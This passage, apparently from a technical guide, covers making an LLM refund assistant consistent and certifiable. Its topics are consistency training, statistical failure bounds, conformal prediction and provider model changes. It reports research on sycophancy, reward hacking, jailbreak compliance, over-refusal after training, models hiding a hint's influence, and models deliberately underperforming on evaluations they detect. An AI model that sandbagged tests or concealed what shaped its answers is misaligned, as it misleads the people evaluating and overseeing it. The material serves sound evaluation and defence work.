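where h₀ is a list of activations from the original model, h is the matching list from the model in training, and the average covers all layers and the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The aim is for the model to process the question as if the added text weren't there.

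The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained separate models for sycophancy (the first two columns of figures) and jailbreaks (the last two).

| Training | Did not pick the user's wrong answer | MMLU accuracy without a hint | Complied with harmful requests in jailbreaks | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
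| On answers | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| On activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

Training on answers almost eliminated compliance with this set of jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. These were chosen to look dangerous, so the model would presumably refuse ordinary requests much less often. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals. On sycophancy, the four Gemma models they tested improved more than Gemini did. Training on answers improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 13 percentage points without reducing their accuracy.

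A shop could use the same method to stop the model from being swayed by customers who add "I'm sure I'm entitled to this". It would pair each request with a copy that includes that sentence, and train the model to give the copy the same decision it gave the original.

Matching whole answers also teaches a model not to mention the hint, because it learns to reply as if the hint weren't there. Someone reading its reasoning may then not notice when the hint did influence the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) instead matches only how often the model gives the answer the hint suggests, with and without the hint. On two open models, this reduced hint-following on new types of hint about as much as standard consistency training did, and the models largely kept their tendency to mention the hint.

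### Training on paraphrases

The same idea applies to rewording. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model leaned strongly towards yes when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly towards no when asked "Is pleural fluid present?"

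They first trained the model only to answer both versions of a question alike, and it learned to say "Yes" to everything. That made it perfectly consistent and no more accurate than chance. They then added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = difference between the two answers + λ × error on the correct answer

With λ at 1, training on 500 pairs of questions reduced the share of 158 test questions that received different answers from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change small enough to be chance. On X-rays from a different collection, the share of questions with different answers fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%. This approach takes fairly little computation, since it trained extra weights equal to only about 0.1% of the model, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

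Ordinary paraphrases are often too easy for a model to learn much from. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write harder ones. They rewarded it for each paraphrase that kept the meaning, differed from its other attempts and caused a question-answering model to get a fact wrong. A paraphrase received no reward if another model judged that the meaning had changed.

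They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases and tested it on up to eight new wordings of each question. The table shows the results on two sets of factual questions, for which the same generator produced both the training and test paraphrases.

| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy across wordings | 21.2% → 26.4% | 14.3% → 17.0% |
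| Questions right in every wording | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| Questions right in at least one wording | 38.3% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

The share of questions that the model got right in every wording more than doubled on both sets. Although the training questions all came from SimpleQuestions, the benefit carried over to the other set and to test paraphrases written by three other models. But the share that the model got right in at least one wording fell, so it had become consistently wrong on some questions it used to get right occasionally.

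Yu and colleagues call this training experiment preliminary. They mainly compare the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B, not with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show how much the harder paraphrases contributed. The trained model also answered from memory and still got most questions wrong. A refund model has the policy and the order in its context, so its results could be quite different.

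### Repeated errors and missed differences

Consistency training relies on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, training can spread the fault to other prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on open models they had trained to misbehave. One group of models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to a maths problem.

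Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs with these methods. Training on activations raised it by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and training on answers raised it by 10.0. Yet the same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model games its test instead of doing the task, by about 50 points. They suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that persists when the prompt changes, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt.

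These models had artificial faults, and the increase in sycophancy was close to zero in models that had already received ordinary assistant training. The practical lesson is to fix known errors before training for consistency. A shop whose model wrongly refuses exchanges should correct that first, or the model may end up refusing them however customers word the request.

Less variety is a milder drawback. Irpan and colleagues noticed that the Gemini model trained on activations explained its refusals more than the one trained on answers. They suggest that training a model to match exact text makes its replies less varied. This hardly matters for refund decisions, but the shop's fine-tuned model would be a poor choice for thinking up shoe names.

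The most serious drawback of consistency training is that the model may learn to ignore information it should use. Gupta and colleagues tested four consistency-training methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B", some of which were correct. On questions the models got wrong without a hint, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The difference was at most seven percentage points for any method, averaged over both models.

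This happens because ignoring the hint completely earns a perfect score under all four methods, so the training doesn't teach the model to recognize when a hint is right. The researchers tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose the training targets for one method. The model then kept more of the hints' useful influence, but also more of their harmful influence.

They also found that the effect often depended on where the hint was. In training, the hint had always come before the question. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. A shop that trains its model to ignore "I'm sure I'm entitled to this" at the start of a message should also test it at the end. Varying the hint's position during training helped, but on Llama it halved the effect for hints at the start.

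Both models were small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason first may do better. But Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result from two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, which also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

An average can hide this kind of damage. Suppose 1,000 customers send variations on familiar requests, of which 900 differ only in wording and 100 differ in a fact that should change the decision. Before training, the model wrongly changes its decision for 10% of the rewordings and misses 5% of the changed facts, which makes 95 errors. After training, it wrongly changes its decision for 2% of the rewordings but misses 20% of the changed facts, which makes 38 errors. Total errors fall by more than half, but the number of customers whose changed facts the model misses rises from 5 to 20.

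The shop should therefore measure the two error rates separately, before and after each change described in this section. The second rate comes from the test versions in the previous section that change the meaning.

Training on correct answers may avoid some of the damage. Gupta and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded the model for answering correctly regardless of the hint. Their models still did well when the hint was right. The shop could similarly train on its past decisions, including customers' claims that turned out to be true as well as false ones.

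## What tests can certify about inputs nobody has tried

A shop can test its refund assistant on thousands of requests, but most of the messages customers send next year will be new. Certifying the assistant means claiming, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that its failure rate on a defined population of such messages is below a given limit. Test results support that claim only if something links the tested requests to the untested ones.

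### Why test results need an added assumption

A program that passed 1,000 tests would still pass them if someone added a line that refuses a refund whenever the order number is 48213, as long as no test used that number. Someone could add such a line for any untested request, so the test results alone can't rule out a failure on any of them.

In many fields, engineers can rely on continuity to judge cases they haven't tested. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that software offers no such assurance, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of a known stress. For example, an assistant that answers correctly about day 12 and day 45 can still be wrong about day 31.

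*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on systems that learn under safety limits, proves a related result for samples. A safe data source and an unsafe one can produce the same clean sample, so a rule that rarely certifies unsafe sources needs a safety margin even when all the observations in the sample are identical.

### Random sampling and the limit after a clean test

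Random sampling is the usual way to link test results to untested inputs. The shop defines a population, such as every refund request from July to September, and picks requests so that each has the same chance of selection. A fault that affects many customers will probably show up in the sample. The faulty line for order 48213 would probably not show up, but it would affect only one order.

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of the population. The chance that n randomly chosen requests include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

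(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n for all but very small samples.

Suzuki gives an upper limit of 4.2% on the failure rate for deployments whose labels stayed the same on all 70 test prompts on the first day. If those prompts were a random sample, labels could still change within a day on about one similar prompt in 24. With 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%, so a perfect score is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

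The table shows how many clean tests each claim needs and how long an employee would take to check the answers at one minute each.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

These limits have 95% confidence, meaning that if the true failure rate is above the limit, a clean test happens less than 5% of the time. The chance that the rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

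Littlewood and Strigini prefer to include the observer's earlier belief in the calculation. They calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failure should give it a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failure. If we count requests instead of time, then after 1,000 requests without failure, the chance of no failure is one in two for the next 1,000 and one in ten for the next 9,000.

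In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the security firm APIsec, examines how well a test result with no failures distinguishes between two possible failure rates. On AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, such a result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The test therefore provides good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

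### When some tests fail

If x of the n tests fail, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of seeing x failures or fewer, and with x = 0 the equation reduces to the earlier one. The equation's solution is the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues apply the two-sided version to repeated replies to a single prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

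| Failures | Limit with 100 tests | Limit with 1,000 tests | Limit with 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 1.69% | 0.170% |

A shop that requires a failure rate below 1% can therefore accept up to four failures in 1,000 tests, but not five. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would still exceed that limit 56% of the time, because it averages five failures. One with a true rate of 0.2% would stay within it about 95% of the time. A shop that expects its assistant to be only a little better than required needs a larger sample.

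### Tests that count for less than they seem to

The calculation assumes that each test is a separate random draw. Suppose the shop instead writes ten wordings of each of 100 requests, and the assistant handles all 1,000 correctly. Because wordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, these count as fewer than 1,000 tests. A common approximation for the effective number is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

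where k is the number of requests, m is the number of wordings of each, and ρ is the correlation between results for wordings of the same request. With ρ at 0.5, this gives 1,000/5.5, or about 182 tests, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. More wordings barely help, because even an unlimited number would count as only 200 tests. A test without failures also gives the shop no way to estimate ρ. It can take a value from an earlier test, or play safe by counting only the 100 requests, which gives a limit of 3.0%.

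Errors in the answer key can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. Suppose staff recorded the wrong decision for ten of 1,000 test requests. An assistant that matches the key every time has made ten mistakes, but its calculated limit is 0.3%. An assistant that applies the policy perfectly appears to fail ten times, so its limit is 1.7%. Errors on this scale are realistic, since researchers found faults in nearly half of the original airline tasks in the agent benchmark described earlier.

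*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers have made very long tests practical. Doubts about the "test oracle", the procedure for deciding whether each output is right, then matter more than the number of tests. The shop can have two employees decide each case separately. If it later rechecks only the cases where the assistant and the answer key disagree, it will miss every mistake they share, so it should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree.

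Tuning against the test also weakens the claim. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 requests, so if the results were independent, at least one would show none 64% of the time. The developer could then pick that prompt and claim a failure limit that the prompt doesn't meet.

One correction is to divide the 5% allowance for error by the number of candidates. With 20 prompts, the limit after a clean test becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/1000), or 0.6%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, divides the allowance by 315 and so needs 171 clean examples to support a 5% limit, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen in advance. The correction works only if the developer wrote all the candidates before seeing the test. If the developer revised the prompt to fix failures found in the test,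 the shop needs a fresh sample, because the old one can't show whether the fix caused new mistakes elsewhere.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. If every test message has an order number starting with "TEST", the results may not carry over to customers. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Running more tests doesn't solve this, because the model may show the same test-only behavior in all of them. The shop can reduce the problem by testing with copies of real requests in exactly the format the live system uses. Checking a random sample of live decisions afterwards is more reliable, because the inputs can't reveal which decisions staff will check.

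Testing on a random sample of past requests also does little to predict failures when users search for them. Suppose an odd phrase that makes the assistant approve invalid refunds appeared in one of last year's 100,000 requests. If someone posts the phrase on a forum, hundreds of people may use it the following week. A customer can also get an invalid refund by repeating the same request. If the assistant wrongly approves it on 1% of runs, a customer who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one approval.

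For this risk, the shop needs people who try to break the assistant. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a sound one. A failed attack is therefore nine times as likely if the system is sound as if it is weak. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 results without a failure to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But an attack that works equally often on both kinds of system provides no evidence when it fails. To know which kind of attack they have, the testers need to try it on systems they already know to be weak or sound.

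### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

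Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 16 days. This also helps with a refund assistant to some extent, because the shop can send thousands of test requests at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. For a claim of one failure in a million, checking the answers takes the 50,000 hours in the table above, or about 25 years of full-time work.

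Fixing each failure and testing again doesn't avoid the problem either. Common faults tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures when that average reached 289 units. When the average reached 1,054 units, the total was about 70 times the average.

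If the shop uses two different models and pays only when both approve, it may make more wrong payments than multiplying their failure rates would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that different versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder. If each model wrongly approves 1% of requests and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly approve only one request in 10,000. Now suppose 10% of requests are hard, and each model wrongly approves 10% of those and none of the others. Each still wrongly approves 1% of all requests, but both wrongly approve one in 1,000, ten times as many, even if their errors on the hard requests are unrelated.

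None of this sets one numerical limit for all systems. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected that some readers had taken such a limit from their earlier paper. They argue that the strongest claim someone can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system may fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

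*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their agent tests, suggests that AI agents need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without human oversight. Demonstrating 99.9% would take about 3,000 random cases without an error, and 99.999% would take about 300,000. Checking 3,000 cases is practical for many companies, but checking 300,000 would take one employee about two and a half years at a minute per case.

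### Forecasting failures from their probabilities

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. If an assistant has a 2% chance of approving an invalid request, it will usually refuse in a single run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of requests.

The researchers measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each test request, either by sampling many replies or, for a specific reply, by using the model's token probabilities. They then rank the requests by p and convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest score should rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend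 it to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a wrong approval, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. In the formula, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the line continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 then has about a 4.6% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. The shop would expect some requests that often go wrong, even though it had tested none of them.

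In tests of how well Claude models resisted requests for dangerous information, the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst request's probability of succeeding were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, so a shop should add a margin to any such forecast.

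The method assumes that the larger set of requests comes from the same source as the test set, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model. It also depends on only ten requests, so one unusual test set can shift the forecast. The models are now old, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase. The approach is useful for finding risks early, but its forecasts have no guaranteed error rate, unlike the limits from random sampling.

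Later work measures rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from an altered, unsafe version of the model, then adjusts for how much less likely the original model is to write them. A bad reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given input.

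*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate the probability of even rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The tests used only small models, and the best method depended on how harmful it is to underestimate the risk. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models for replies that use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. A shop therefore can't rely on a rare-failure estimate made for a different model or someone else's customers.

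### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets the assistant return a set of possible decisions instead of one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right decision. Suppose the shop has 99 past requests with known correct decisions. For each request, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct decision, so a high score means the model did badly. It takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

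If the next request comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every decision with a probability of at least 20%. A request with a 90% probability of "approve" and 10% of "refuse" gets only "approve", and the shop can act on it. A request with 60% for "approve" and 40% for "refuse" gets both and goes to staff.

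The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but more requests then go to staff. The 95% is an average over all requests. If 80% of requests get a single decision and all the errors are among them, 6.25% of the automatic decisions could be wrong. Most of the errors could also involve one product.

For free-text answers, *SAFER* (2025) samples several replies to a question, filters them, and uses past examples to limit how often the remaining set contains no acceptable answer. This helps an employee who can choose from the set, but a customer who needs one answer still depends on someone to pick it.

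A shop might let the assistant decide alone whenever its confidence is above some level. A simple rule is to choose the level at which past errors just meet the target. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) checked such choices in 190 evaluations, requiring that at most 5% of them miss the target when repeated with new data. The simple rule failed this requirement in 147 evaluations, and on average it missed the target 29% to 48% of the time. A rule with a statistical margin missed it only 1.5% to 2.7% of the time, but allowed 51 to 165 fewer automatic decisions per 1,000.

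These methods still depend on past and future requests coming from the same population. If the inputs change in arbitrary ways, there is no guarantee, as *ShiftGuard* states for its own bounds.

### Proofs and checks that cover every input

When the set of possible inputs is small enough, the shop can test all of them. Suppose customers fill in a form by choosing from 30 product types, 12 reasons and 4 conditions, with no box for free text. Staff can check the assistant's decision on each of the 1,440 combinations. If the shop then stores those decisions, or runs the model on a server that always gives the same output for the same input, it knows the decision for every possible form. Adding a free-text box would remove this guarantee, because customers could type more messages than anyone could test.

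Proofs about long replies are much harder, even for one fixed prompt. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token replies, so the researchers search the branches most likely to contain harmful text and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. The total is a proven lower bound on the chance of harm. The method can therefore prove that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but it can't prove that the model is safe, because any harmful replies the search missed would raise the total.

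If the assistant has to answer with a single token, such as "A" for approve or "R" for refuse, the tree has only one level. Anyone who can read all the token probabilities then knows the exact chance of each decision for that prompt. This is another reason to keep the decision separate from the letter to the customer.

Hard checks go further because they cover every input by restricting the output. An ordinary program between the assistant and the payment system can block any refund above the price of the order, however the customer words the request. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly recommend designing aircraft systems so that their reliability doesn't depend on quantities nobody can measure.

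The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the check, the check has no bugs, and the recorded price is right. Littlewood and Strigini point out that mathematical proofs of software have similar limits, because a proof can contain errors and applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, not to the real thing. A check also covers only what a program can verify, such as whether two amounts match, and not whether someone has worn the boots.

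A check can also leave some requests without an answer. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) has models turn written descriptions into formal engineering designs and returns each design for correction until it passes a conformance check. All 604 test cases eventually passed, which puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the share that would never pass. This limit applies to the mix of prompts and models tested, and the paper makes no claim about arbitrary inputs. Passing the check doesn't show that the design is what the user wanted.

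### A certificate for a refund assistant

The shop can put its claim and assumptions in a one-page certificate. It should set the passing threshold before it runs the test, and apply it to the upper limit on the failure rate, not to the observed rate. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) did this in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* for small language models on four routine jobs, such as approving computer commands and choosing tools. None of the 16 combinations of model and job passed. When they also tried reworded prompts, a few results beat the threshold, but none by enough to rule out luck.

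The certificate below uses invented figures.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All 48,000 refund requests in English that customers typed on the website from 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Settings | The model's dated version, the provider's own API, temperature 0, reasoning off, system prompt 14, returns policy of 1 June 2026 |
| Requirement | Wrong decisions on fewer than 1% of requests, with 95% confidence. The assistant passes if at most 12 of 2,000 decisions are wrong |
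| Sample | 2,000 requests drawn at random, one run each. Two employees decided each case without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third settled disagreements |
| Result | 9 wrong decisions (0.45%), with an upper limit of 0.78%. Pass |
| Exclusions | Messages written to trick the assistant, products added after 30 September, and other languages. No separate claim for any product type or any single request |
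| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or as soon as any setting changes |

The settings include the route to the model because, as Suzuki concluded, a record naming only the model doesn't identify what someone has validated. Temperature matters too. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling replies to one prompt produced no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0.

The certificate expires in December because Christmas returns change the mix of requests in January. Until then, if the shop gets 16,000 similar requests a month, it should expect about 72 wrong decisions and have enough staff to correct up to 125.

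A manager might also want to use the certificate for gift cards. Suppose the sample included 100 gift card requests, and the assistant made two of its nine wrong decisions on them. The upper limit for gift cards alone is then 6.2%, far above the 1% requirement. The shop should have staff decide gift card requests until it has tested the assistant on a larger sample of them.

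## Keeping answers steady when the model or service changes

The refund assistant's certificate lapses as soon as any setting changes. The shop makes some of these changes itself, such as a new system prompt, but the provider makes others, which the shop may notice only when the assistant starts making different decisions.

### What can change without the user doing anything

The model behind a name can change. Between June and November 2026, OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to a new version four times. Menu options can change in the same way. ShaggyBeats, in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, complained on OpenAI's forum that a ChatGPT setting had switched models without a warning. (Any email would have gone to a promotions folder.)

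Providers also change hidden instructions and how much reasoning their models do. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a system prompt update on 22 January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Earlier that month, OpenAI had shortened the thinking time for two ChatGPT settings and accidentally shortened it for a third, "Extended". OpenAI took 25 days to restore that setting, and until then people who had chosen it to get more reasoning got less than before.

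Routing is the choice of which model or server handles a request. For example, ChatGPT can switch subscribers to another model when they reach a message limit. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the update changed only the model they get after reaching the limit, so the same question could get a different style of answer before and after that point.

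Even the output of Suzuki's repeatable document assessment system changed with the type of GPU and the settings that control how the server schedules requests. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see which GPU or settings are in use.

If the assistant looks up documents before it answers, any change to those documents changes its context. An employee might edit the returns policy deliberately, but software can also change a document's text by accident. When Suzuki turned off batch invariance in the program that reads scanned pages and processed 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of the 42 documents that needed this program.

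### What a fixed version covers

Users can request a particular version of a model by using a dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes older documentation in which OpenAI promised not to make changes that would affect the outputs of such versions. A copy of OpenAI's documentation hosted by Apidog recommends that customers use fixed versions and run their own tests.

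The tests are necessary even when the model version is fixed, because the service around the model can still change. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI corrected an error in how its service prepared images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The error had made the models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI kept the same model names after correcting it. A shop that used either model to judge the condition of boots from customers' photos could have started getting different decisions that day. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In Suzuki's study, some labels also changed between days although the model name stayed the same.

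A replacement version may also reject an old setting such as temperature zero. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that Claude 4.7 and later models do. GPT-6 Astra also rejects temperature zero and doesn't report token probabilities, so anyone who switched to it would lose greedy decoding and any check that reads those probabilities directly.

### Three service faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse, although the models themselves had not changed.

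The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A blog post by Winsome Marketing, a weaker source, says that it initially affected 0.8% of requests and that about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got at least one degraded response. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. One user could therefore get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed no problem.

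The second fault was easier to see because some users found Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that a change meant to speed up the service sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. The fault lasted four days on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and nine days on Sonnet 4. It didn't affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

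The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. It interfered with the step that finds the most probable tokens, and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Greedy decoding depends on this step, so setting the temperature to zero does not protect against such a fault.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The reports were also hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September, 18 days after the second fault began, that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place.

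Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The shop can run a similar check on every reply, because a program can easily spot Thai script in an English letter.

### How long providers keep a version

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in its API, and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

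| Version | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Time from version date to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
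| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |

The three months for GPT-4.1 are half of OpenAI's stated minimum, and OpenAI gives no reason on its retirement page. A shop would be wise to expect a forced change about once a year, with two months to prepare. It should also check the retirement schedule of the service through which it uses the model, because Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models.

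A model removed from an app can still be available through the API. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October 2026, but developers can still use it through the API, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains. OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns includes a specialised cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 but not the main model.

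Old conversations don't stay on their original model either. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations with it continued on newer models, so a different model answered any follow-up questions.

Some users care a great deal about such changes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after complaints. OpenAI (2026) says that some paying subscribers preferred GPT-4o and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that users started petitions to bring the model back, and that some called it a best friend. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* saw the campaign as a symptom of the problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people. A test that counts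 only correct answers would not have predicted the reaction.

### What a comparison of two versions can get wrong

Before the old version shuts down, the shop should run it and its replacement on the same requests. Such a comparison can mislead, as an early study of GPT-4 shows.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

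Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but it had not lost an ability, since neither version could really tell whether a number was prime.

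Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. The June version scored 51%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. The March version scored 84%, which is hard to explain if it was only repeating "prime". The reply was right about the flaw in the original test, but it may have been wrong to dismiss any loss of ability.

A refund test with only valid requests would have the same flaw, so the shop's test needs plenty of requests that the assistant should refuse.

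A change in formatting can also be mistaken for a change in the quality of answers. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test didn't check whether the code was correct. If the new version of the refund assistant puts its decision in a different place, the shop has to fix the program that reads it, but the decision itself may be fine.

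### Counting the answers that flip

For each request, the shop checks whether the old and new versions got the decision right. The useful numbers are how many decisions are newly wrong and how many are newly right. Here are two possible results from 1,000 requests:

| | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in accuracy | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 40 | 40 | None | 8% |
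| Second update | 30 | 10 | 2 points lower | 4% |

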